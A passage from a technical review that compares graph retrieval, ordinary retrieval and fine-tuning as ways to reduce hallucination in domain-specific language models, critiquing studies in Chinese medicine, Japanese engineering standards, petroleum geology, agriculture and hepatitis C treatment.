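On the collected records, SFT made the answers look much more like the reference answers. BLEU rose from 0.09 to 0.39 and ROUGE from 0.32 to 0.64, while CCHR and FactScore hardly moved. The paper's overall score averages all eight measures, so it doesn't show this difference. It rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with SFT, and BLEU and ROUGE account for 87% of that rise. The reference answers follow a fixed template, so the model could have made most of this improvement by learning the template.

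DPO then raised both hallucination measures, by 0.018 and 0.024. It also raised the score for avoiding forbidden herb combinations from 0.88 to 0.94. If that score is the share of formulas that break no rule, violations fell from about 12% of formulas to 6%. That would be a useful gain, but 6% would still be far too high for a system that patients might use without supervision.

The clinical questions give almost the opposite result. SFT supplied 97% of the total improvement in CCHR over GraphRAG alone and 98% of the improvement in FactScore, and DPO added very little. GraphRAG without fine-tuning had a lower CCHR than LLaMA alone, possibly because patients describe their problems loosely, so the retrieved material fits less well, and a model that hasn't been fine-tuned handles poorly matched material badly. This would agree with the RAFT experiments, in which some models did worse when given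 documents until they were trained with documents.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the collected-data test with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tried a version with extra pre-training on the raw formula records. Together with the ordinary RAG systems, this gives seven comparisons of SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO:

| Retrieval | Base model | Test | Change in CCHR | Change in FactScore |
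|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | LLaMA | Collected | +0.018 | +0.024 |
| Graph | Unclear, with extra pre-training | Collected | +0.009 | +0.000 |
| Graph | Qwen | Collected | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| Graph | LLaMA | Clinical | +0.005 | +0.002 |
| Ordinary | LLaMA | Collected | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Ordinary | Qwen | Collected | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| Ordinary | LLaMA | Clinical | −0.027 | −0.028 |

The large gain in the first row doesn't recur in any other row. With ordinary retrieval, DPO mostly made hallucination worse, and with LLaMA on the collected records it also cut BLEU from 0.3641 to 0.1216. The paper doesn't explain why. If DPO had taught the model to avoid false statements in general, it should have helped with ordinary retrieval too. Perhaps the preference pairs for ordinary retrieval were poor, or that training run went wrong. The results give only weak support for DPO, and only with this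 graph system.

The paper gives no margins of error. If CCHR is a share of answers, the choice of questions alone could easily produce a difference of 0.01 between two equally good systems on 5,000 questions, or 0.008 on 7,600. The true margin may be a little smaller, since all the systems answer the same questions. By that standard, only the first and last rows of the table show a clear change in CCHR. Training the same system again could also change its result, and Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each system.

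The paper gives different scores for the unmodified Qwen model on the collected records in two tables. FactScore is 0.9063 in one and 0.9263 in the other, a gap nearly as large as DPO's best gain. CCHR differs by exactly 0.01 and ROUGE is 0.02 in one table and 0.31 in the other, while BLEU is identical. This pattern looks more like a correction or a copying error than a second measurement.

### The missing fine-tuned model

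The paper lacks a model trained on the same questions and answers without graph summaries, which a four-way comparison would need. The closest substitute is TCMLLM, an earlier system from another group. Its training data contains only the herbs in each formula and their roles, so it never learned to give contraindications or tongue and pulse signs. Its low completeness scores are therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone could achieve with ZhiFangDanTai's richer data.

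Even with this handicap, TCMLLM did well on the clinical questions. Its FactScore was 0.91, against 0.77 for LLaMA alone and 0.93 for GraphRAG with SFT. Fine-tuning without retrieval produced about 86% of the improvement, using narrower data. A properly matched model might have closed the rest of the gap, which would mean the graph added nothing to factual accuracy on these questions. The team could have settled this with little extra work, since it already had the data and the training code and only needed to delete $c$ from the prompts.

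The confusion over the base model's name also makes the gain harder to interpret. If the fine-tuned systems started from Llama3-Chinese-Chat and the "LLaMA alone" row refers to one of Meta's own models, part of the gain comes from Chinese training that others had already done on the base model.

### Were the test questions new?

Zhang and colleagues built the graph from the same dataset they drew the 5,000 test records from. They don't say whether they removed those records from the graph, or whether the test records are separate from the 60,000 they used for SFT. If they drew the two sets independently from all 80,000 records, about 3,750 of the test records were also training examples.

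The sample answers that include rhinoceros horn suggest that the test records did stay in the graph. They respond to a question from the collected data about a patient with chest distension, low fever and weight loss. GraphRAG without fine-tuning recommends Aurantii Immaturus Pill and lists eight ingredients, including the horn, hogfennel and costus root. The two fine-tuned graph systems list the same eight. A model without fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a list from memory, so the record was most likely in the graph. The collected-data test would then measure how well each system looks up a known record, which is useful but isn't evidence about patients whose symptoms match no record closely.

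The Haodf.com consultations are hard to accept as a cleaner test, even though they come from outside the formula databases and, according to the paper, the model had no additional training on them. The full system's BLEU score is 0.45 on these clinical questions, higher than its 0.42 on data like its training data. Practitioners who wrote their formulas independently would be unlikely to match the model's phrasing so closely. The reference answers may follow the same template as the training data, perhaps because a model helped to write them.

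The paper also lists about a third less training computation in the clinical table than in the collected-data table, even for TCMLLM, which retrieves nothing and should be the same model in both. The models may have had a separate round of training for the clinical test, as the dataset does include 22,800 training consultations, or the difference may be an arithmetic mistake. Training on similar questions could therefore explain part of SFT's large effect on the clinical questions, and someone would need to rerun the test to find out.

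### Who marked the answers

The paper doesn't identify who or what scored the answers. Eleven systems answering 12,600 questions produce 138,600 answers, too many for practitioners to check by hand, so a language model probably did most of the scoring. The paper reports no comparison between these scores and practitioners' scores. The same scorer may also have chosen the preferred answers in the preference pairs, in which case DPO would have trained the model to produce answers favoured by the scorer that evaluated it.

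The comments on the sample answers are the only direct evidence of how the answers were marked, and they are inconsistent. For the patient with chest distension, the comments on GraphRAG's answer list rhinoceros horn, ophiopogon and sophora root as erroneous additions and hallucinations. ZhiFangDanTai's answer contains all three, but the comments on it praise its "correct herb combinations" and "near-zero hallucinations".

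TCMLLM gets similar treatment. Its answer for the same patient gives a dose in grams for every herb, yet the marker criticised it for lacking dosage information. The marker used identical wording for its answer to another question, where the doses really were missing. These are only a few examples, and the full test may have used a different marking procedure. But if the same standards produced the scores in the tables, the differences between systems partly reflect which system the marker expected to win.

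There are also plain reporting errors:

- The average for the DeepSeek model is 0.5536, the lowest in its table. Its eight scores add up to 5.5363, so somebody divided by ten instead of eight. The correct average is 0.6920, close to the 0.6959 of LLaMA with ordinary RAG.
- In the table on extra pre-training, the row for ZhiFangDanTai is identical to the row for its Qwen version elsewhere. Either this row has the wrong base model or the whole table uses Qwen without saying so. The finding that extra pre-training doesn't help survives both possibilities.
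- The paper describes the Kimi and DeepSeek models as having 7 billion parameters, but says that the team timed them through the companies' own platforms, which ran much larger models.

None of these errors changes the ranking of the main systems, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables carefully. That matters when the conclusions depend on differences in the second or third decimal place.

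### Does a graph beat ordinary retrieval?

Before fine-tuning, GraphRAG beat ordinary RAG by 0.02 to 0.03 on CCHR in both LLaMA tests. After SFT the lead almost vanished, with 0.9290 against 0.9285 on the clinical questions. With Qwen, GraphRAG kept a lead of 0.03 on CCHR but had almost none on FactScore. How the graph is divided also seems to matter. When the team reduced its seven communities to two, the average over all eight measures fell from 0.82 to 0.74, below the 0.81 of ordinary RAG with SFT.

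Studies of other subjects give graph retrieval a mixed record. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared several methods with the same chunk size and the same answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their questions need one fact, others need several facts joined together, and a third group has no answer in the documents, so that the right response is to say so. The scores are percentages (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer in the first two columns, and accuracy in the third):

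| Method | One fact | Several facts | No answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 96.0 |
| Graph triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 98.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search (entities and detailed summaries) | 63.0 | 61.7 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search (broad summaries) | 54.5 | 45.2 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 (a graph that points to original passages) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary RAG did best on questions that needed only one fact, but two of the graph methods slightly outperformed it on questions that needed several. Triples alone did badly, largely because only about 66% of the correct answers appeared as entities in the graph.

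The last column is the most relevant to hallucination. With broad summaries in its prompt, the model answered about four in five of the questions it should have declined. A summary that covers a whole topic nearly always contains something that looks relevant. ZhiFangDanTai also answers from a merged summary, and it could fail in the same way when no formula in the graph suits the patient. Improving the graph doesn't necessarily solve this. When Han and colleagues built their graph with GPT-4o instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and used a larger answering model, overall accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 89% to 81%.

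Some of the enthusiasm for graph retrieval comes from flawed comparisons. Researchers often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by comparing LightRAG, a graph system, with itself. One set of LightRAG's answers beat the other by 90% to 10%, because the judging model tended to pick the answer that came first and the one that was longer. A difference of 25 tokens in answers of about 200 tokens could shift the win rates by more than 50 percentage points.

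Zeng and colleagues then evened out the lengths, showed each pair in both orders, allowed ties and repeated the test 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat ordinary RAG on 66.70% of questions about agriculture, but in the corrected test it won 39.06%. Allowing ties explains part of the drop, but ordinary RAG now came out ahead overall. Two other graph systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG and FastGraphRAG, kept modest leads over ordinary RAG that generally grew with the size of the collection. Both also used more tokens than ordinary RAG. Microsoft's system used 326,200 per question, about 77 times as many.

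The corrected test is still limited evidence about hallucination. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no reference answers and rated qualities such as comprehensiveness and directness, not factual accuracy. The questions also came from a knowledge graph, which may have favoured the graph systems.

*GraphRAG Analysis for Financial Narrative Summarization* (Shukla, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) used summaries written by people as reference answers. A small model, Mistral-7B, summarised the annual reports of British companies, and a separate model compared its summaries with the human ones. Ordinary RAG scored higher than GraphRAG on all four measures. With ordinary RAG, the summaries contained 27% of the key facts, against 6% with GraphRAG, where they tended to mention growth or an acquisition but leave out the figures.

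The graph could hold only the entity types listed in its extraction prompt, and the default list was short. Shukla and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the prompt, adding types such as revenue, debt and dividend. GraphRAG then overtook ordinary RAG on directness (83 against 80), but still captured only 10% of the key facts. The result may be partly because a 7-billion-parameter model is weak at extraction. The extraction model suggested in ZhiFangDanTai is the same size, though the records it would process are shorter and far more regular than annual reports.

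More recent results are mostly similar. In *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026), Microsoft's system came last in factual correctness on most datasets, while ordinary vector retrieval was among the best. The pattern reversed on two other datasets, including one about COVID-19. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) reports that graph methods did not consistently beat BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s, on documents that mix text with other material such as images.

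The type of question explains much of this variation. According to *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), ordinary retrieval suits looking up separate facts, and graphs suit questions about how facts connect. Matching a patient's symptoms to a formula record is mostly a single look-up, so ordinary RAG should do it well if each record is kept whole. Deciding whether that patient can safely take the formula may require combining facts about pregnancy, other illnesses and each herb. A graph is most likely to reduce dangerous errors in these safety decisions, but none of ZhiFangDanTai's eight measures scores the accuracy of contraindications separately.

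## River standards and petroleum geology: training small models on graph facts

ZhiFangDanTai trains its model on prompts that already contain a graph summary. A simpler approach turns each relation in a graph into questions and answers and trains the model on those alone, so that it learns the facts and needs no retrieval afterwards. Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, tried this with Japanese engineering standards, and a small fine-tuned model outscored a larger model that used GraphRAG. A Brazilian team working on petroleum geology instead used its graph to train a model to find the right answer among supplied passages.

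### From 268 relations to 715 training pairs

Japan's River and Sediment Control Technical Standards are a multi-volume set of government rules for surveying, planning, designing and maintaining levees, dams and similar structures. Yasuno built a graph of them by hand, with 200 nodes and 268 relations. Of the nodes, 141 stand for parts of the documents, such as chapters and sections, and the other 59 for facility types, hazards, techniques and other engineering concepts. Each relation has one of 11 names, such as REQUIRES or MITIGATES, so the graph can distinguish a hazard that a structure protects against from one that damages it.

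Yasuno gave each relation to a language model with 20 billion parameters (a "20B" model) and asked it for three question-answer pairs. For "sabo dam REQUIRES stability calculation", the pairs could look like this (the wording is invented):

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which calculation does the design of a sabo dam require? | A stability calculation. |
| Does a sabo dam need a stability calculation? | Yes, the standards require one. |
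| Why does a sabo dam need a stability calculation? | To confirm that the dam will not slide or overturn under the load of water and sediment. |

The first two answers contain only information from the relation. The third adds a reason, which the 20B model would have to take from its memory or from other graph content in its prompt. Yasuno mentions no check of the training answers against the standards, so any mistake the 20B model made in those answers became a training target.

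Three pairs for each of the 268 relations would make 804, but the final set has 715, mainly because the model sometimes timed out or produced output that the software couldn't read. About half of these pairs (361) cover the layout of the documents, such as which chapters a standard has, and another 143 cover where the standards describe a facility or define a technique. Only 211 cover engineering relations such as REQUIRES.

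Yasuno then fine-tuned an 8B model on the pairs. The prompts contained the question but no graph content, so the loss was $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, without the $c$ that appears in ZhiFangDanTai's version. Training took less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

### The fine-tuned model against GraphRAG

The test had 100 questions, and Yasuno excluded any that shared too many character pairs with a training question. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored each answer from 0 to 3. Accurate, specific answers that correctly cited standards, chapters or technical concepts scored 3, and mostly correct answers without that support scored 2. Answers with important errors or omissions scored 1, and wrong or missing answers scored 0.

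| System | Average score | Scored 3 | Scored 0 or 1 | Average length (characters) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 20B model | 2.29 | 60% | 28% | 2,349 | 42.2 |
| Same 20B model with GraphRAG | 2.62 | 77% | 13% | 2,452 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuned 8B model, no retrieval | 2.92 | 92% | 0% | 284 | 14.2 |

The GraphRAG system searches the graph with five fixed queries and gives the model up to 2,000 characters of the best-matching records, without a model-written summary.

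The gaps are too large to blame on the choice of questions. The fine-tuned model leads GraphRAG by 0.30, with a standard error of only about 0.08. It is much harder to say what caused the lead.

### Why the fine-tuned model may have won

The two systems have different base models, both from the Swallow family of models adapted to Japanese. Comparing the GraphRAG result with the plain 20B model is fair, but the fine-tuned model started from an 8B model that Yasuno never tested without fine-tuning. The results don't show how much the 715 pairs added, because the untuned 8B model might have scored well too.

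The choice of base model can matter considerably. In a follow-up study, *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs*, Yasuno (2026) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters identically on 4,000 pairs from the same graph. Their average scores ranged from 2.42 to 2.82, a spread of 0.40, which is larger than the fine-tuned model's lead over GraphRAG in the first study.

The prompt format may also have handicapped the 20B model. It is derived from GPT-OSS, a family that normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but Yasuno's format made it start directly with the final answer. On three questions the plain model then repeated a short phrase hundreds of times, and these loops account for all of its zero scores. GraphRAG and the fine-tuned model both scored 3 on those questions. If the plain model had also scored 3, its average would have been 2.38, and GraphRAG's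 gain would have been 0.24 instead of 0.33. The other 0.09 comes from avoiding loops, which is useful but doesn't reduce false statements.

Differences in answer length may also have affected the results. At least half of the plain model's answers took between 43.5 and 43.9 seconds, as one would expect if a length limit cut them off. The fine-tuned model was trained on short answers and wrote about an eighth as much, and shorter answers alone can make hallucination appear to fall. In the follow-up study, the four models' scores fell as their answers grew longer, from 310 characters for the best model to 677 for the worst. Four models are too few to prove that length affected the scores, and the better ones may simply have been more concise, but the pattern is a reason to compare answers of similar length.

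The judge is the most serious weakness. Yasuno defines its score as a function of the question and the answer, and does not mention reference answers or text from the standards in its prompt. The judge would therefore have had to rely on its training for facts such as which chapter covers emergency inspections of sabo dams, yet the study assumes that general-purpose models like this one lack reliable knowledge of the standards.

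This matters all the more because about 70% of the training pairs are about where something appears in the standards, and the scoring rules reward citations of chapters. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to cite chapters confidently, and a judge without the standards could not reliably tell a right chapter from a wrong one. Yasuno reports that the plain model sometimes cited articles that don't exist, so invented citations are a real problem in this field, but the scores don't show how many remained after fine-tuning.

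The fall in poor answers from 28% to 0% is therefore weak evidence of less hallucination. Three of the plain model's 28 poor answers were loops. Yasuno describes the other 25 as fluent and generally correct, but missing the specific values, chapter references or exceptions required for full marks. Most of the improvement could come from more specific answers, which would be useful to engineers if the specifics were right.

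### The limits of a small graph

Yasuno attributes the result to the graph covering too little of the standards. When a question falls outside the graph, GraphRAG retrieves nothing useful or something misleading. On the question about emergency inspections of sabo dams, for example, GraphRAG retrieved irrelevant records and scored 0, while the plain model scored 1 and the fine-tuned model scored 3.

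This explains GraphRAG's failures better than it explains the fine-tuned model's success. All 715 training pairs come from the same 268 relations, so fine-tuning couldn't have given the model a fact that the graph lacked, unless the 20B model added it while writing the answers. The 8B model most likely had some information about inspections already, and fine-tuning trained it in how to present an answer.

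Three questions with short numerical answers, on dam sedimentation, average rainfall over a river basin and the classification of landslide activity, also point to the graph's limits. The plain 20B model scored 3 on each, and the fine-tuned model scored 2. Yasuno attributes this to the larger model's better memory for exact figures. But GraphRAG used the same 20B model and scored 2, 1 and 1, so the retrieved records seem to have led it away from answers it would otherwise have given. A relation such as "sabo dam REQUIRES stability calculation" has no place for a threshold or a coefficient. A graph for engineers needs to store those values as node properties, along with the clause of the standard each comes from.

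The follow-up study used templates and a language model to produce 5,578 pairs from the same graph's 268 relations, or about 21 for each. The best model scored between 2.82 and 2.86 after training on 4,000 pairs, compared with 2.92 in the first study after training on 715. The two tests may not be identical, but there is no sign of a gain, which is unsurprising because rephrasing the same facts adds no new ones.

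Neither study tested the fine-tuned model with GraphRAG, so the river-standards work provides no direct evidence on whether the two methods work better together. The first study lists this combination as its most urgent next experiment, but the follow-up examines only training size, base models and compression.

### Petroleum geology: learning to find the answer

Caldas, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing a Small Language Model for Closed-Domain Portuguese RAG*, trained a model on prompts that included context, as ZhiFangDanTai does. Their source was PetroKGraph, a Portuguese graph of oil wells, fields, rocks and basins. Domain specialists helped define its concepts, and its contents come largely from company databases, tables compiled by geoscientists and reports from Brazil's petroleum agency.

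The team extracted relations from a reduced version of the graph and used 29 hand-written templates to turn them into questions, answers and short passages. Because no language model wrote the answers, errors in the graph would still reach the training data, but no new ones would be added. Each answer also agrees with its passage because both come from the same relation. The templates produce less varied text than a model would, which is a reasonable trade-off for that guarantee.

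One question is "In which basin is the Jiribatuba field located?" The prompt contains the ten passages whose text is most similar to the question. The first passage places the field in the Camamu-Almada basin, and others give the basins of fields such as Camarão Norte and Igarapé Maripá. The model has to choose the passage about the right field. It is also instructed to say if there isn't enough information.

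The full set had 17,874 items, which the team reduced to 5,714 by removing many of the easiest. Around 4,000 of these served as training data for Nous Hermes 2, a 7B model, and training took 36 minutes on four graphics cards. Caldas and colleagues then gave 300 other questions to this model, to the untuned version and to two OpenAI models from 2024. All of them received the same passages. The figures are percentages, and the last four columns show accuracy for each type of question:

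| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Property of one entity (197) | One relation (60) | One relation, several answers (13) | Several relations (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Hermes 2, untuned | 73.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 31.7 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Nous Hermes 2, fine-tuned | 93.0 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 86.7 | 46.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 68.0 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 20.0 | 69.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 85.2 | 97.0 | 21.7 | 69.2 | 100 |

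A program measured accuracy by looking for the expected names in each answer, and a language model measured faithfulness by checking each claim against the passages, much as in FActScore. These results are much better evidence than the river scores because both measures compare the answers with something definite.

The petroleum study also isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which the river study does not. The first two rows use the same base model and passages, so fine-tuning added 20 points of accuracy to a system that already had retrieval. Neither the base model nor the fine-tuned one was tested without passages, so half of the four-way comparison is missing. The training and test questions come from the same graph, so the fine-tuned model may have memorised some facts about its fields and wells. Removing the passages from the test prompts would show how many.

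GPT-4o was marked correct on all 30 questions that involve several relations but on only 13 of the 60 that involve one, which should be easier. These 60 questions account for its entire deficit against the fine-tuned model, which it matched or beat on every other type. The passages supported 86.5% of the claims in its answers to the 60 questions, so it was mostly not inventing facts. It may have taken facts from the wrong passage, or it may have given the right fact in a form that the program didn't accept. In the second case, part of the fine-tuned model's gain would come from learning the wording of the templates. Caldas and colleagues print no sample errors that could show which explanation is right.

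Faithfulness improved far less than accuracy, from 82.3% to 84.9%. On questions with several answers, such as which rock units a well passes through, it fell from 85.8% to 47.7%. This result is based on only 13 questions, but the fall is steep, and the training data had just 244 questions of this kind. A model that has mostly learned to give one answer may handle lists badly. A developer could easily test this by adding more questions with list answers to the training data.

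The team also tested whether specialisation had made the model worse at reading other material. On English questions about news, accuracy was 96.3% before fine-tuning and 95.9% after. When four of the five documents were irrelevant, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 76.1%. With 36 passes through the training data instead of four, accuracy with the irrelevant documents dropped to 69.5%, while accuracy on petroleum questions rose by less than two points.

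### Teaching facts or teaching their use

The river model has to produce facts from its weights, such as that a sabo dam requires a stability calculation, while the petroleum model has to select which of ten passages answers the question. Only the petroleum model can use an updated graph without retraining, but the river model is simpler to run and faster because it needs no database and processes a shorter prompt.

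By contrast, *RAGU* (2026) describes Meno-Lite-0.1, a 7B model whose training instructions teach it to use context instead of recalling facts. The reasoning is that a small model's limited capacity is better used for language skills than for knowledge that retrieval can supply.

A more worrying objection to teaching facts is that it may cause hallucination. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause.

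They fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, when the model had learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained only known facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained on the mixed data than when trained on known facts alone.

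LoRA gave little protection. In the 1.5B model, final accuracy was at most 83% with LoRA, compared with 78% with ordinary fine-tuning. This result is relevant to ZhiFangDanTai, the river model and the petroleum model, which all used LoRA or its compressed form.

Kaplan and colleagues traced the damage to interference between similar names. They invented places such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which country each one was in. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model could start misplacing real cities such as Milan. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 10.3 points. It fell by only 2.1 points when the invented places had random codes for names, although the model learned those facts equally well. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4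 when they were random codes.

Earlier studies describe related side effects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites one which found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026) cites another in which training on poorly remembered facts led a model to give generic, plausible answers even when it had the relevant knowledge.

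Specialist graphs contain many similar names, so training on them seems likely to cause this interference. Yasuno's model was probably affected less than the models in these experiments, because it was trained on only 715 pairs, three times each. For the same reason, it may have learned more about the form of the answers than about the facts. Yasuno didn't test whether the training made the model forget earlier knowledge. Caldas and colleagues tested general reading but not recall without documents, so their results don't rule out this kind of forgetting either.

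### Ways to avoid the damage

Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to train only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. This suits developers who don't need to teach new facts. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the facts it had known, but it learned only 1% of the new ones.

The second remedy, self-distillation, allows new facts. The developer freezes a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and penalises later training for moving away from that copy's predictions:

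$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D(\pi_{\text{copy}}, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The frozen copy acts much like the reference model in DPO. With this penalty, the model learned 93% of the new facts and still answered 91% of the old questions correctly. A team that wants the river model's speed should therefore consider self-distillation, though nobody has yet shown that it works on a specialist graph.

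A third approach removes unfamiliar facts from the training answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each reference answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered every question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. Another model then rewrote the reference answer without the rejected claims. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge were kept.

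A 4B model trained on the rewritten answers made fewer false statements but also said less. When asked for 500 biographies, it refused 252 times, compared with 4 times after ordinary SFT. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, which implies that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Many engineers would accept that trade-off where an error could lead to a damaged dam, but they would need another source for the answers the model declined to give.

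Retrieval can be that source. Becker and colleagues count only the claims that a model must supply from its own knowledge, not those already in the prompt. By this standard, the petroleum examples are safe whenever the right passage is among the ten, because the model can take a fact such as the Jiribatuba field's location from the passage. ZhiFangDanTai's examples are safe only where the graph summary supports the whole reference answer. The river examples have no context, so every unfamiliar fact in them carries the risk.

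The choice of questions matters too. Yasuno's first study sought three pairs for every relation, whether or not the model already knew the fact, so half of its training set covered the layout of documents. GraphGen, a method from 2025, is more systematic. According to *EmbGen* (2026), it builds a graph from source documents, identifies knowledge gaps, and samples the graph to write questions about single facts and questions that connect several. For example, it could combine the relation about stability calculations with one stating that sabo dams protect against debris flows, and ask which calculation a structure for that purpose requires.

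However, concentrating on gaps means training on facts the model doesn't know, which caused forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. If the finished system will have retrieval, a developer can still use GraphGen's questions, but should put the relevant graph facts in each training prompt. The model then practises connecting unfamiliar facts without having to memorise them.

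## Agriculture, hepatitis C and finance: combining training with document retrieval

The river study tested its fine-tuned model only without retrieval, and the petroleum study tested its model only with it. Researchers using ordinary documents rather than knowledge graphs have several times compared models with neither retrieval nor fine-tuning, with each alone, and with both. Their results help show whether the gains from the two methods add up or whether both mostly correct the same errors.

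### Agriculture

For *RAG vs Fine-Tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) collected 573 documents about farming in Washington state, totalling about two million tokens. A language model wrote questions from the documents, and Llama 2 13B answered them using retrieved passages. The team then fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4, on the questions and answers, without any passages in the training prompts.

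The test had 273 questions. For each one, GPT-4 listed what a good answer should contain and scored the answers from 0 to 1 against that list. An answer about the cherry bark tortrix (an orchard moth), for example, should mention that it has one generation a year, flies from May to September and spends the winter as a larva under the bark. GPT-4 also compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These are the results for GPT-4 as the model under test, in percentages:

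| | Score against the list | Same, with retrieval | Fully correct | Same, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without fine-tuning** | 75 | 80 | 36 | 60 |
| **With fine-tuning** | 81 | 86 | 45 | 61 |

In the scores against the list, retrieval alone adds 5 points, fine-tuning alone adds 6, and the combination adds 11, exactly the sum of the two. But the gains in the share of fully correct answers don't add up in this way. Retrieval alone adds 24 points and fine-tuning alone adds 9, so the combination would reach 69% if the gains were additive. It reached 61%, with about three more questions fully correct than with retrieval alone.

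The list gives partial credit, so fine-tuning may have added relevant points to answers that were still incomplete. Llama 2 13B shows the same pattern. With retrieval, the fine-tuned version and the ordinary chat version each gave fully correct answers to 49% of the questions.

Even the 6-point gain is uncertain. With only 273 questions, two equally good models could differ by that much because of which questions were chosen, though this is less likely if they tend to fail on the same ones. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, and it helped to write the questions and graded the answers.

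Better retrieval might have achieved as much as fine-tuning. The system gave the model three passages per question, which included the source passage 81.5% of the time. Ten passages would have included it 93.6% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-4, by comparison, took 56 high-end graphics processors a day and a half. Combining the methods also means paying for both. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) separates the costs of retrieval, which come from embedding the documents and searching them for every question, from those of fine-tuning, which is priced per training token.

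Balaguer and colleagues did not measure hallucination in the four-way comparison. They define a score for groundedness, which is close to faithfulness, but don't report it for the four conditions. GPT-4 also marked an answer about herbicide-resistant wheat as correct even though it made several claims that were not in the reference answer, because those claims seemed relevant. An answer could therefore get full marks and still contain a false statement. Models did make false statements. For example, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model named the Pacific rattlesnake when asked for the only spider in the Pacific Northwest known to be venomous to humans.

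### Hepatitis C

*From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo and the European guidelines for treating hepatitis C, and human experts marked the answers. One of the 15 questions comes from a patient who has just been prescribed an antiviral and forgot to mention taking dabigatran, a blood thinner.

The team tested the model alone, with the most relevant paragraph of the guidelines, with the ten most relevant paragraphs, and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it first on the text of the guidelines and then on questions and answers that covered their content.

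Four authors of the guidelines and four other liver specialists marked the answers without knowing which system wrote them. An answer counted as accurate only if it was entirely correct, informative and free of hallucinations. The researchers also wrote 25 patient cases and checked whether each system listed all the suitable drug treatments and no unsuitable ones. The figures are percentages:

| System | Accurate, guideline authors | Accurate, other specialists | Correct treatments (median of ten runs) |
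|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 37 | 50 | 24 |
| With one paragraph | 82 | 60 | 58 |
| With ten paragraphs | 92 | 93 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned | 72 | 77 | 66 |

Retrieving ten paragraphs gave the best results throughout. The guideline authors preferred answers based on one retrieved paragraph to those of the fine-tuned model, while the other specialists had the opposite preference. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the specialists often disagreed about individual answers, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on a single judge, human or automated.

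The scores on the 15 questions probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Giuffrè and colleagues used those questions to decide how to divide the guidelines and how many paragraphs to retrieve. On the 25 cases, which they did not use to tune the system, retrieving ten paragraphs scored 10 points higher than fine-tuning, compared with 20 points higher in the guideline authors' marks on the 15 questions.

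The study did not test retrieval and fine-tuning together. On the 15 questions, fine-tuning could have added at most 8 points to retrieval's score, so a combined system could hardly have shown much benefit. The patient cases leave more room for improvement, because the best system failed on about a quarter of them. Choosing a treatment requires applying several rules to one patient, and training might help with that even when the model already has the right paragraphs.

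### When retrieval does better alone

Fine-tuning can also make a system with retrieval worse. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that took place after their models' training data ended. They gave each model the relevant Wikipedia passages through retrieval, through fine-tuning or through both. The fine-tuning was unsupervised, which means that the models learned to predict the text of the passages, not to answer questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

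| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

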